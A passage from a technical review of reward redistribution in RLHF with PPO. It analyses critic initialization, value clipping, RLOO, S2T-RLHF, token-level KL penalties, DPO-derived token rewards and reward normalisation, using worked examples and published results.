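| Terminal reward, copied critic | 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
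| RED, critic at zero | 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| RED, copied critic | 1 | −2 | 4 | −1 |

The last row counts the prefix scores twice. Each token before the last gets double its share of credit, and the excess is subtracted at the last token, where the critic predicted another 1.5 but the reward was only 0.5. At $\lambda = 1$ this correction reaches every earlier token in full, but at $\lambda = 0.95$ it shrinks with each step back, so early tokens in a long response keep the doubled credit.

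The double count could worsen the shortening of responses that Yuan and colleagues traced to copied critics. If prefix scores rise by 0.01 per token because the text is becoming more complete, GAE with $\lambda = 0.95$ gives a token far from the end an advantage of about 0.2 from that rise alone, and the double count raises this to 0.4. A simple remedy is to copy the reward model's body but initialize the critic's output layer to zero, which keeps the features and removes the second $\Phi$.

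The two middle rows agree, as Wiewiora's equivalence would suggest, but his result covers tabular learning. For a neural critic, the agreement lasts beyond the first batch if training changes only the final linear layer. Let $h(s)$ be the fixed features that feed this layer, so that $\Phi(s) = w_0 \cdot h(s)$. The terminal-reward run starts with weights $w_0$ and the RED run with weights of zero. On the first batch, the advantages are equal and RED's forecasts and targets are both lower by $\Phi$, so the errors and gradients are equal. With the same data and plain gradient steps, the two sets of weights therefore differ by exactly $w_0$ after every batch.

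The two runs no longer agree when the whole network is trained, because the gradient reaches the features through the output weights, which differ between the runs. If the output layer starts at zero, the features get no gradient on the first step. Training can also overwrite what was copied into the critic, while RED keeps adding the same $\Phi$ from outside, so the critic has to learn any correction.

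The critic's starting point therefore affects what a comparison between RED and the terminal reward measures. Li and colleagues list an initial critic among the inputs to their algorithm but don't specify where its weights come from. If they copied the reward model, the terminal-reward baseline had RED's shares as its TD errors from the first batch, and RED began with the double count, so its higher scores need some other explanation. If they used a new output layer, RED had information that the baseline could have obtained by copying the reward model. Testing both rewards with both starting points would take four sets of runs.

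### Value clipping

Many PPO implementations also limit how far the critic's forecast moves in one iteration. They replace the squared error by

$$\max\Big(\big(V - \hat{G}\big)^2,\; \big(\operatorname{clip}(V,\, V_{\text{old}} - \epsilon_v,\, V_{\text{old}} + \epsilon_v) - \hat{G}\big)^2\Big),$$

where $\hat{G}$ is the target and $\epsilon_v$ the clip range. Once a forecast has moved more than $\epsilon_v$ towards its target, the clipped term is the larger of the two. That term no longer depends on $V$, so the token stops contributing a gradient.

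The critic's clip is in units of reward, whereas the policy's clip limits a ratio of probabilities, so the effect of the critic's clip depends on the size of the target. Chan and colleagues used a range of 0.2 for every method and task. Under the terminal reward, a forecast that starts at zero and has to reach a score of 6 needs about 30 iterations at 0.2 each. Under a uniform split, the target halfway through the response is 3, which takes about 15 iterations, and near the last token one iteration is enough. The limit isn't strict, because updates at other prefixes also move the forecast. It was more likely to matter in the dialogue task, where the trainer made 10 passes over each batch, than with a single pass.

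Using the same value-clipping range for every method slows the terminal-reward critic more than the others and may have contributed to its higher value loss. Runs without value clipping, or with a range proportional to the spread of the targets, would show how much, if at all, it contributed.

A prefix-based split doesn't change what the clipping range means, since a change of 0.2 in $V$ is also a change of 0.2 in $V + \Phi$. It changes only how far the critic has to move. In the running example, the exact forecasts before the fourth token were 1.6 under the terminal reward and 0.1 under RED. A critic copied from the reward model starts at 1.5. At 0.2 per iteration, it is half an iteration from the first target and seven from the second, so value clipping prolongs the double count.

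### Training the critic before the policy

Yuan and colleagues address the critic's poor starting point by training it before PPO. They freeze the policy, continuously generate responses from it, and fit the critic to the observed rewards-to-go ($\lambda = 1$) while monitoring the value loss and explained variance. Both measures are appropriate because the target doesn't change. They then load the trained critic at the start of every PPO run.

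The loss fell in two stages, quickly at first and then slowly. They interpret the quick stage as the critic finding the right range of values, much as an ordinary warm-up would, and the slow stage as learning which tokens are better than others. To see how much pretraining was useful, they compared accuracy on AIME after 100 steps of PPO:

| Critic pretraining steps | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | 20.6% |
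| 100 | 30.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% |

They suggest that the longest run overfitted. The gain from 50 to 100 steps fits their view that the slow stage matters. But the five-point drop from 100 to 150 steps, on a small set of competition problems, could also be noise, in which case part of the gain could be too. Response length is better evidence, because its early collapse no longer occurred with a pretrained critic.

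Pretraining the critic and RED both supply information about unfinished responses before the critic could have learned it during PPO. Pretraining estimates $V^*$ for the actual policy, but it requires generating many responses that don't improve the policy. RED needs almost no extra computation, but its prefix scores may be a poor approximation to $V^*$. If pretraining succeeds, RED adds no further information in the first batches.

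Anyone who combines the two has to pretrain the critic on RED's rewards. A critic that learned $V^*$ from terminal rewards would give $V^* + \Phi$ once the split is switched on, which is another double count. With a whole-response split, pretraining doesn't remove the gradient bias.

### Removing the critic

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) dispenses with the critic. It samples $K$ responses to each prompt and gives every token of response $i$ the same weight, its score minus the average score of the others:

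$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j .$$

GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and usually divides by its standard deviation.

If the program adds up the token rewards before applying these formulas, a split that preserves the total doesn't change the weights. RED's offset depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every response and cancels in the subtraction. For example, four responses with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 get RLOO weights of 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2. With a prompt-only score of 0.8, their RED returns are 1.2, 0.2, −0.8 and −1.8, and the weights are the same. A constant offset doesn't change the standard deviation, so GRPO's weights stay the same too.

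Li and colleagues nevertheless report different results for RLOO with and without RED, using $K = 4$ and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model:

| | RLOO | RLOO with RED |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, test score | −0.079 | 0.253 |
| Question answering, training-set score | 1.264 | 0.298 |
| Summarisation, test score | 0.202 | 0.205 |
| Summarisation, training-set score | 0.192 | 0.189 |
| Safety task, helpfulness score | 1.326 | 2.270 |
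| Safety task, harm score (lower is better) | 0.852 | 2.049 |

The summarisation rows are what one would expect if the split did nothing, but the other rows are not. On question answering, RED raised the test score by 0.33 but lowered the training-set score by almost 1, so that result is hardly evidence of better optimisation. On the safety task, the model became more helpful but much more harmful, and the share of safe responses fell from 44% to 37%.

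Either the runs vary this much by chance, or the program did something other than add up the token rewards. The paper gives no formula for RLOO with token rewards, and its pseudocode ends once the rewards are computed. The hyperparameter table also lists "rollouts top-k" as 1, which taken literally means that the model always picks its most probable token. All four responses to a prompt would then be identical, and their scores would give ordinary RLOO no training signal. The entry is probably a mistake for top-p, a sampling setting for which 1 means no restriction.

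Presumably, the program used rewards-to-go, with the other responses' average return as the baseline. If the running example's response is the one that scored 2 in the group above, and the prompt-only score is 0, its weights would be 2, 1.5, 2.5 and 0.5 instead of 2 at every token. This estimate is valid because $\Phi$ is again only a baseline. A potential is most useful in a method without a critic, such as RLOO, where RED in effect supplies a fixed one.

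It can also add noise. Near the end of a response, the prefix score already accounts for most of the final score, so the reward-to-go is close to zero. If responses to the prompt score about 3 on average, late tokens get weights of around −3 in good and bad responses alike. These weights cancel in expectation but not in any one batch. Subtracting the other responses' average reward-to-go at the same position would remove most of this noise without introducing bias. For uniform, attention and Shapley shares, switching to rewards-to-go would bring back the bias that whole-return weighting avoids.

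Logging the weight on every token for one batch, with and without RED, would show whether the two RLOO programs differ. If the weights match, the differences in the table are due to chance.

### Weighting the advantage instead of the reward

*S2T-RLHF* (sentence-to-token) reweights a single advantage $A$ per response, whose baseline can come from a critic or the batch average. The weights don't enter the critic's target, so the method avoids the problems of shrinking or jagged targets.

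The method first divides the credit among sentences. For each sentence it makes up to three copies of the response, each with one word of that sentence deleted, and records how much the score falls and how far the sentence's embedding (a vector that represents its meaning) moves. A regression turns these observations into an influence vector $v_i$ for the sentence. The sentences then share the credit by a rule modelled on Nash bargaining, an economic theory of how parties divide a joint gain. The program looks for positive coefficients $b_i$ such that

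$$u_i b_i = 1, \qquad u_i = \sum_j (v_i \cdot v_j)\, b_j ,$$

and gives sentence $i$ the fraction $u_i / \sum_j u_j$.

When the influence vectors are at right angles to one another, the solution sets each $u_i$ to the length of $v_i$, so a sentence's fraction is proportional to how strongly it influences the score. A sentence that lowers the score gets the same fraction as one that raises it by the same amount.

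A small network then divides each sentence's fraction among its tokens. The resulting weights $w_t$ are positive and add up to 1 over the response. Multiplying them by the number of tokens $T$ makes their average 1, and the token's advantage is

$$A_t = A\,\big[(1-\eta) + \eta \operatorname{clip}(T w_t)\big].$$

The setting $\eta$, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the weights affect the advantage, and the clip keeps the weights within fixed bounds. The published hyperparameter tables list neither $\eta$ nor the bounds. Suppose a 40-token response has a 10-token sentence and a 30-token sentence, and each gets half the credit, spread evenly over its tokens. Then $T w_t$ is 2 in the short sentence and 0.67 in the long one. With $\eta = 0.5$ and no clipping, the advantage is multiplied by 1.5 in the short sentence and 0.83 in the long one.

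The token network trains together with the policy, whose loss *S2T-RLHF* gives as $-A_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$. When a response has a positive advantage, the network can reduce this loss by moving weight to tokens that already have high probability under the policy. The loss contains no information about which tokens raised the score. Consistent with this, pretraining the network didn't make RLHF more stable, and *S2T-RLHF* attributes the benefits to the bounded structure of the weights.

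In the main experiments, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on human preference data for helpfulness and harmlessness. A larger reward model than the one used in training then compared responses in pairs. On prompts from the same dataset, the results were:

| *S2T-RLHF* against | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with the terminal reward | 51.1% | 39.5% |
| ABC | 48.7% | 43.8% |
| SCAR | 45.8% | 44.1% |

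Across five datasets, the method won more often than it lost in 12 of 15 comparisons. The exceptions were two toxicity datasets against ABC and a set of adversarial prompts against SCAR. The lead over SCAR was wider when GPT-4o-mini judged smaller models (45.6% to 35.3% in one setup and 46.3% to 35.6% in another).

The evidence that redistribution makes training more stable is weaker. Over the first 1,000 steps, the average step-to-step change in the PPO objective was 0.001 with redistributed rewards and 0.011 with the terminal reward, but in steps 5,000 to 6,000 the figures were 0.007 and 0.011. The reported spreads over three seeds are larger than these differences. In one run at a high learning rate, the training rewards of ABC and SCAR fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run, while the bounded weights avoided this. One run is not enough to estimate how often this failure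 happens.

Some of the gain may have little to do with finding the right sentences. With equal fractions for every sentence instead of the bargaining rule, the method still won 51.4% and lost 38.8% of comparisons against the terminal reward, compared with 53.3% and 38.3% for the full method in the same test. A second variant gave each sentence credit in proportion to its length, and a third spread credit evenly within sentences. Combining the second and third would give every token a factor of 1, leaving plain PPO with one advantage per response. This control is missing, and it would separate the effect of the weights from the effect of dropping token-level GAE.

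The method also slows training. A PPO step took 21.2 seconds, compared with 11.7 for the terminal reward, 13.2 for ABC and 27.0 for SCAR. Most of the extra time was spent estimating the sentences' influence from the edited responses.

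## The per-token KL penalty

When β is above zero, each token's reward combines a share of the score with a KL penalty, and their relative size can affect what the model learns. The discount stays at γ = 1 and the mixing weight at m = 1.

### Adding the penalty to the shares

The KL penalty is already a dense reward, so RED, ABC and SCAR split only the reward model's score across tokens. Chan and colleagues note that the penalty acts only as a regulariser and provides no information about how to raise that score.

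Suppose the response in the running example has log-ratios of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and β = 0.1. The penalties are then 0.01, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward: token rewards | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.02 | 1.99 | 1.92 |
| Terminal reward: reward-to-go | 1.92 | 1.93 | 1.97 | 1.99 | |
| Uniform: token rewards | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 1.92 |
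| Uniform: reward-to-go | 1.92 | 1.43 | 0.97 | 0.49 | |
| RED: token rewards | 0.49 | −1.04 | 1.98 | 0.49 | 1.92 |
| RED: reward-to-go | 1.92 | 1.43 | 2.47 | 0.49 | |

With the KL penalty, RED's rewards-to-go still differ from those of the terminal reward by 0, 0.5, −0.5 and 1.5, the prefix scores before each token. The penalty changes both TD errors by the same amount, so a prefix-based split of the reward still amounts to adding Φ to the critic.

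Splitting the whole-response score across tokens before subtracting the KL penalty keeps each token's penalty with that token. If a program instead subtracted the total penalty of 0.08 first and then split the remaining 1.92 by ABC's weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, the tokens' shares of the penalty would be 0.008, 0.016, 0.048 and 0.008. The third token's share would be three times the second's, even though the second token moved furthest from the reference model.

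Even in the right order, a whole-response split upsets the balance between score and penalty. Before the critic's forecast, the weight on token $t$ is

$$(1-f_t)\,R \;-\; \beta\sum_{k\ge t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid s_k)},$$

where $f_t$ is the fraction of the score already paid. The score shrinks along the response and the penalties don't. For uniform shares and a fixed length, the update at token $t$ therefore trades score against drift as if the KL coefficient were $\beta/(1-f_t)$. In the running example this rises from 0.1 at the first token to 0.4 at the last. In a 200-token response with β = 0.05 it reaches 10, which would hold the last few tokens close to the reference model whatever they did for the score.

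### When the penalty is larger than the share

A score of 2 spread evenly over 200 tokens gives each token a reward of 0.01. With β = 0.05, a token with a log-ratio of 0.5 incurs a KL penalty of 0.025, so its combined reward is −0.015. The settings in the ABC experiments give similar sizes. A score of 6 over 150 tokens is 0.04 per token, and at their starting coefficient of 0.2, the penalty for a log-ratio of 0.2 cancels that reward.

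A negative combined reward is harmless when λ = 1. The token's advantage includes all later rewards at full weight, so it depends on whether the token improves the whole remaining return. Under the terminal reward, most tokens that are more likely under the policy than under the reference model get a negative reward, and PPO can still reinforce them.

When λ is below one, GAE counts a token's own penalty in full but discounts a score that arrives many steps later. The table shows how much a token with a log-ratio of 0.5 has to raise the final score before the update favors it over an alternative with a log-ratio of zero. The values are for a token 150 steps before the end of a 200-token response, with β at 0.05, a critic that outputs a constant, and equal later penalties for the two tokens.

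| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward | 0.025 | 55 |
| Uniform split | 0.033 | 0.25 |
| RED, if the prefix score rises at once and stays up | 0.025 | 0.025 |

At λ = 0.95 with an untrained critic, early tokens get almost no signal from the terminal reward, so the KL penalty mostly just pulls them back to the reference model. Splitting the reward uniformly reduces the problem, but an improvement must still be ten times larger than it should be to outweigh the penalty. RED gets the trade-off right if the reward model recognises the improvement immediately. A trained critic closes the gap in the first row.

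### The KL-regularised optimum

The objective is to maximise the expected score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For each prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $R = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$, and substituting this into the objective turns it into

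$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained and the KL divergence can't be negative, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, which reweights the reference model's responses by $e^{R/\beta}$. With β = 0.1, if one response scores 0.1 higher than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by 2.7.

The optimum is the same under every split that preserves the return or shifts it by a constant that depends only on the prompt. Such a constant multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, which $Z(x)$ absorbs. With a uniform, attention or Shapley split, PPO's updates can still be biased away from this optimum.

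The same optimum can be written one token at a time. Let $W(s)$ be the largest expected reward-to-go, net of future KL penalties, that any policy can achieve from prefix $s$, with $W = 0$ after the end. If $r(s,a)$ is the reward for token $a$ before its penalty and $s'$ is the prefix it creates, then

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a)+W(s')-W(s)}{\beta}\right).$$

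Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, build a training algorithm on this relation. A prefix-based split adds $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward and lowers $W$ by $\Phi$ at every prefix. The exponent becomes

$$r+\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\big[W(s')-\Phi(s')\big]-\big[W(s)-\Phi(s)\big],$$

all divided by β, and the potentials cancel. Each next-token probability at the optimum is unchanged.

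### RED's formula for a single token

In an appendix, Li and colleagues give a shorter expression for the best next-token probabilities after redistribution:

$$\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)\,e^{c_t/\beta}.$$

This contains the token's immediate share $c_t$ but not the value of what follows. In a two-token example, the reference model gives A and B equal probability as the first token, and only one continuation is possible after each. The prompt-only score is 0 and β = 1.

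| First token | Immediate share | Final score | Probability by RED's formula | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The formula gives more probability to the token that looks better at first but leads to the worse response. The resulting policy's expected score minus the KL penalty is 1.16, compared with 1.50 for the untrained reference model and 1.62 for the optimal policy.

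The formula is correct only if the remaining future value, $W(s')-\Phi(s')$, is the same for every possible next token, so that it cancels when the probabilities are normalised. Li and colleagues write the normalising factor as $Z_t(x)$, a function of the prompt and the position, but in general it depends on the whole prefix. They then cancel these factors between two responses to conclude that DPO can implicitly perform any redistribution. This cancellation requires the same condition. The RED algorithm is unaffected because PPO trains on its rewards-to-go and never uses the formula.

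One potential always satisfies the condition, namely $\Phi = W$, which leaves no future value at all. Under the terminal reward, the share it gives each token is

$$W(s_{t+1})-W(s_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

at every token before the last, and the last share, $R-W(s_T)$, has the same form. The log-ratio between the optimal policy and the reference model is thus itself a prefix-based split of the score, short by the prompt-only constant $W(x)$. Nobody has the optimal policy before training, but an approximation to it could supply the shares.

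### Rewards from a DPO model

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, take that approximation from direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses with the same loss as a reward model, except that it replaces the score by a coefficient times the log-ratio between the model and the reference. The trained model $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$ therefore implies a reward for every token. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), runs PPO on

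$$r_t = w\log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}+R\,\mathbf 1[t=T],$$

where $w$ sets the weight of the DPO rewards and $R$ comes from a separate reward model.

The first line of the published derivation omits a β in front of $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but the next line is correct and the result still holds. Because each chosen token determines the next prefix, the log-ratios of the optimal policy add up to the total reward minus a constant that depends on the prompt. Preferences between whole responses identify only that total, so they can't show that this is the right way to divide it among tokens. The division matches the one that the potential $W$ would produce, provided DPO has come close to the optimum.

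If $w = \beta$, the reference model cancels from the dense part, which becomes

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Averaged over the trained model's own responses, the sum of these rewards is −β times the KL divergence from the DPO model. PPO would then pull the policy towards the DPO model instead of the reference, and the optimum with the score included is $\pi_{\text{dpo}}\,e^{R/\beta}$, suitably normalised. For other weights, the optimum is proportional to

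$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{w/\beta}e^{R/\beta}.$$

Zhong and colleagues used $w = 0.05$ and β = 0.01 in their main experiments, a ratio of 5. Leaving the score aside, a response that DPO had made twice as likely relative to the others would become 32 times as likely. The dense part therefore rewards going well beyond the DPO model, although the score limits this because it enters with a weight of 1. (Their trainer also normalises rewards, which changes the effective coefficients.)

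RTO isn't a split of the score, since it adds the DPO model's own judgement of the response to the return. To separate the two effects, Zhong and colleagues also ran a version that subtracts the total DPO reward at the last token. The return is then the score again, apart from the KL penalty, and the DPO log-ratios serve only as a potential. Two further versions kept RTO's total but paid it later, at the end of each sentence or at the end of the response. All runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and a language model judged the responses on two benchmarks, with corrections for length or style:

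| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| PPO with the terminal reward | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| RTO, paid at the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO, paid at the end of the response | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| DPO log-ratios as a split of the score | 27.5 | 19.2 |

The last row is close to RTO on both benchmarks, so most of the gain came from the timing of the rewards rather than the change in their total. Delaying the same rewards to the end removed most of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 and all of it on Arena-Hard. With an exact critic, moving a prefix-based reward to the end would make no difference. But these runs used λ = 0.95 and allowed responses of up to 1,024 tokens, so a delayed reward depended heavily on the critic to reach early tokens.

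The comparison with ordinary PPO is less controlled because the network sizes and learning rates differed. The PPO baseline used an 8-billion-parameter reward model and copied it into the critic, while RTO used 1-billion-parameter networks for both. RTO's lead can't come from a larger reward model, but it might partly come from better settings. RTO matched PPO's final AlpacaEval 2 result with about an eighth of the data.

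In a smaller summarisation test judged by GPT-4, RTO won 67% of comparisons with PPO and 61% with DPO, on 100 examples each. PPO won only 41% of comparisons with the supervised model, which suggests that the PPO baseline was poorly tuned.

Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, keep RTO's token reward and change the policy loss. They split each response into spans wherever the model wrote a token with a probability below 0.05, subject to limits on the length and number of spans. They average the PPO loss within each span and give extra weight to spans with high losses. In one version, a span's weight grows exponentially with its loss. The other version adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the span losses to their average. At the first gradient step, a token's loss is minus its advantage, so the extra weight goes to spans that did worse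 than the critic predicted.

On mathematics, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method beat RTO by up to 4.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. The coding results, with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, put the gain in a different light:

| | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 84.8% | 69.4% | 40.5% |
| PPO | 84.2% | 68.6% | 37.8% |
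| RTO | 87.8% | 60.6% | 37.8% |
| Robust RTO, exponential weights | 85.4% | 70.2% | 40.5% |
| Robust RTO, standard deviation | 88.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% |

RTO scored almost nine points below the supervised model on MBPP and nearly three points below it on LiveCodeBench. The robust versions recovered all or nearly all of that loss, but only the one with exponential weights beat the supervised model, by 0.8 points on MBPP. The robust versions took 16% to 17% longer to train than RTO.

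### Estimating the penalty from one token

Papers often write the penalty at each token as a full KL divergence, the average log-ratio over every possible next token, as Li and colleagues and Chan and colleagues do. But Li and colleagues' pseudocode uses the standard form, which subtracts only the sampled token's log-ratio. The two forms have the same average, but they train the model differently when used as rewards.

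The full KL average over possible next tokens depends only on the prefix. Subtracting it from the chosen token's reward therefore acts as a baseline and doesn't penalize that token for its own departure from the reference model. It only penalizes earlier tokens for leading to that prefix. The sampled log-ratio depends on the chosen token and gives the right gradient. PPO treats the trained model's probability in this log-ratio as a constant, but this doesn't change the gradient on average, because the omitted term is a multiple of the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which is zero.

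The sampled log-ratio is noisy and can be negative. A popular alternative, often called k3, is

$$e^{-\ell}-1+\ell,$$

where $\ell$ is the log-ratio. It is never negative and has the same average as the log-ratio. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the trained model gives them 0.6 and 0.4.

| | Token at 0.6 | Token at 0.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 0.182 | −0.223 | 0.020 |
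| k3 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.020 |

With the log-ratio, the token that has become too likely receives a larger penalty than the other, so the update moves the probabilities back towards 0.5. With k3, it receives a slightly smaller penalty, so the update moves them further away. An estimator can therefore measure the KL divergence well and still fail as a penalty in the reward. For a run with token-level rewards, k3 is suitable for logging, but the penalty subtracted from the reward should use the plain log-ratio.

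### Putting the penalty in the loss

A trainer can also leave the penalty out of the rewards and add β times the KL divergence at each sampled prefix to the policy loss. The objection to using the full KL divergence as a reward doesn't apply here, because the trainer differentiates the average over possible next tokens directly. GAE and the critic then use only the score, and the rewards no longer show how large a token's share of the score is relative to its penalty.

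Moving the KL penalty from the reward to the loss changes the objective unless the rewards still account for later penalties. Suppose the first token can be A or B and β = 0.1. After B, the response scores 0.8 with no further drift from the reference model. After A, it scores 1 if the next token is one to which the reference model gives a probability of 1%, and 0 otherwise. The penalty for that token is 0.1 × 4.6 = 0.46, so A is worth about 0.54 after the penalty and B is worth 0.8. If the penalty is in the reward, the reward-to-go of A includes it and the update favors B. If the penalty is only in the loss, it applies to the token after A but not to the choice of A, so the advantage compares a score of nearly 1 with 0.8 and favors A.

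Brown and colleagues avoid this problem in the version of PPO they analyse by putting the KL divergence at the current prefix in the loss and the divergences at later prefixes in the return. At γ = 1, the per-token divergences add up on average to the divergence for the whole response, so no part of the penalty is lost or counted twice.

Their own algorithm, KLQ, goes a step further and has no separate policy loss. It defines the value of a token as

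$$Q(s_t,y_t)=V(s_t)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

and fits this quantity to observed returns by least squares, which trains the policy and the value function together. They prove that its updates match those of a modified PPO with KL penalties in the loss. Its TD error is $r_t+V(s_{t+1})-Q(s_t,y_t)$, with $r_t$ here excluding the penalty. Substituting the definition of $Q$ gives the ordinary PPO TD error with the sampled log-ratio subtracted, so a prefix-based split would again act by adding Φ to $V$.

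In tests with 1-billion-parameter Pythia models on summarisation and dialogue, KLQ did about as well as PPO on the regularised objective and won more of the comparisons judged by a language model. These results support KLQ's treatment of the penalty, but Brown and colleagues used the terminal reward throughout, so they didn't test it with redistributed token rewards.

### Adaptive coefficients

A trainer can adjust β to keep the measured KL divergence near a target. After each iteration, Ziegler and colleagues compute the relative error, (KL − target)/target, clip it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiply β by 1 plus a tenth of the clipped error. If the target is 6 and the measured value is 9, the error of 0.5 is clipped to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. At that rate, β would double in about 35 iterations.

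Chan and colleagues used adaptive KL control in all three of their tasks, starting at β = 0.2 with a target of 6. Under this control, two runs that differ only in how they split the score across tokens can end up with different coefficients. If one split makes the model drift faster, the controller raises β only for that run. The final rewards then come from optimizing different objectives, even though all the listed settings match. Logging β alongside the reward would reveal this.

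A fixed KL target also constrains each token more tightly in longer responses if, as in TRL, it applies to the sum over the response. A target of 6 allows an average log-ratio of 0.24 per token in a 25-token review but only 0.04 in a 150-token one. In the ABC length experiment, this would have tightened the per-token constraint for every method as the reviews grew longer.

### Reward against KL

A model can often raise its score by drifting further from the reference model, so a plot of reward against KL divergence is more informative than reward alone. Each level of KL divergence has a highest achievable expected score, and policies proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R/\beta}$ trace out this frontier as β varies. How the reward is split across tokens doesn't change the frontier, though a better split can bring training closer to it.

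Chan and colleagues found that ABC earned a higher reward than the terminal-reward run at almost every level of KL divergence. ABC's reward and KL rose fairly steadily together, while the terminal-reward run overshot in KL and then came back as it converged. They warn that stopping training at a KL limit could end such a run too early. An adaptive coefficient that reacts only after KL passes its target could contribute to an overshoot, but ABC used the same controller and moved more smoothly.

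Cao and colleagues report a similar advantage for SCAR over the terminal reward on film reviews, plotting reward against the square root of the KL divergence. SCAR got more reward at the same divergence, and they take this as a sign that the gains are genuine and don't come from unnatural text. The plot doesn't establish this, because the reward comes from the same classifier used to train the model, and text that exploits the classifier's mistakes would also score well.

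On question answering, by contrast, Li and colleagues saw RED's KL divergence rise sharply at the start of training and then level off, while its reward rose above that of both PPO with the terminal reward and ABC. Across their models, higher reward generally went with higher KL divergence. The early rise fits the calculation for λ = 0.95, the value they used. In that calculation, the terminal reward keeps early tokens near the reference model until the critic improves, but RED's rewards do not. However, any method that learns faster would also move away from the reference model sooner, so faster learning alone could explain the rise.

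The extra drift probably doesn't cancel RED's gain on the objective that PPO was maximising. RED's test score was 2.02 higher than PPO's, and β was 0.02, so RED's KL divergence per response would have to exceed PPO's by 101 to cancel the gain. But with such a small β, the objective penalises drift from the reference model only lightly. Showing that RED finds better responses for the same amount of drift would require comparing the two at equal KL divergence, for example by training each with several values of β.

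## Normalising the rewards

A reward model's scores have no natural zero, and their average and spread vary between models. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of an early OpenAI summarisation project, trained reward models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the same data. Their mean scores were 2.1, 0.9 and 4.8, with standard deviations of 1.7, 1.4 and 1.9.

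Trainers therefore often normalise, which usually means subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. They can normalise the score before splitting it, the shares after the split, or the advantages that GAE produces. The table compares these three options, assuming that $\gamma = 1$ and the whole score is split. $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and $c$ and $\sigma_c$ are those of the shares.

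| Normalised quantity | Total of the shares | Signs | Balance with the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, $(R-\mu)/\sigma$ | $(R-\mu)/\sigma$ | Uniform and attention shares are all negative if $R<\mu$ | Same as a KL coefficient of $\sigma\beta$ |
| Shares, $(c_t-c)/\sigma_c$ | $(R-cT)/\sigma_c$ | Every share below $c$ becomes negative | Same as $\sigma_c\beta$, plus a charge of $c$ per token |
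| Advantages | Unchanged | Every advantage below the mean becomes negative | Unchanged |

RED's total also differs by its usual prompt-only constant.

### Normalising the score before the split

Dividing the score by $\sigma$ makes it smaller or larger relative to the KL penalty, which the trainer subtracts later:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(\mathbb{E}[R]-\mu-\sigma\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\Big).$$

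Neither the factor $1/\sigma$ in front nor the constant $\mu$ affects which policy is best, so the KL coefficient in the original units of the score is $\sigma\beta$. With $\beta = 0.05$, it would be 0.083, 0.068 and 0.096 for the three reward models above. *The embarrassing redundancy of reward whitening and reward normalization in PPO* (2023) concludes that normalising is unnecessary, because changing the KL coefficient and letting the critic adjust has the same effect. This is correct for a terminal reward. Normalising is still convenient, because a given $\beta$ then sets the same penalty per unit of drift, measured in standard deviations of the score, for every reward model.

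Implementations differ in whether they divide scores by their standard deviation. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) explains that the code of Ziegler and colleagues rescales the scores of the pretrained model's responses to mean 0 and variance 1. The later summarisation project only shifts the scores so that human-written reference summaries average 0, which doesn't change the scale of the scores relative to the KL penalty.

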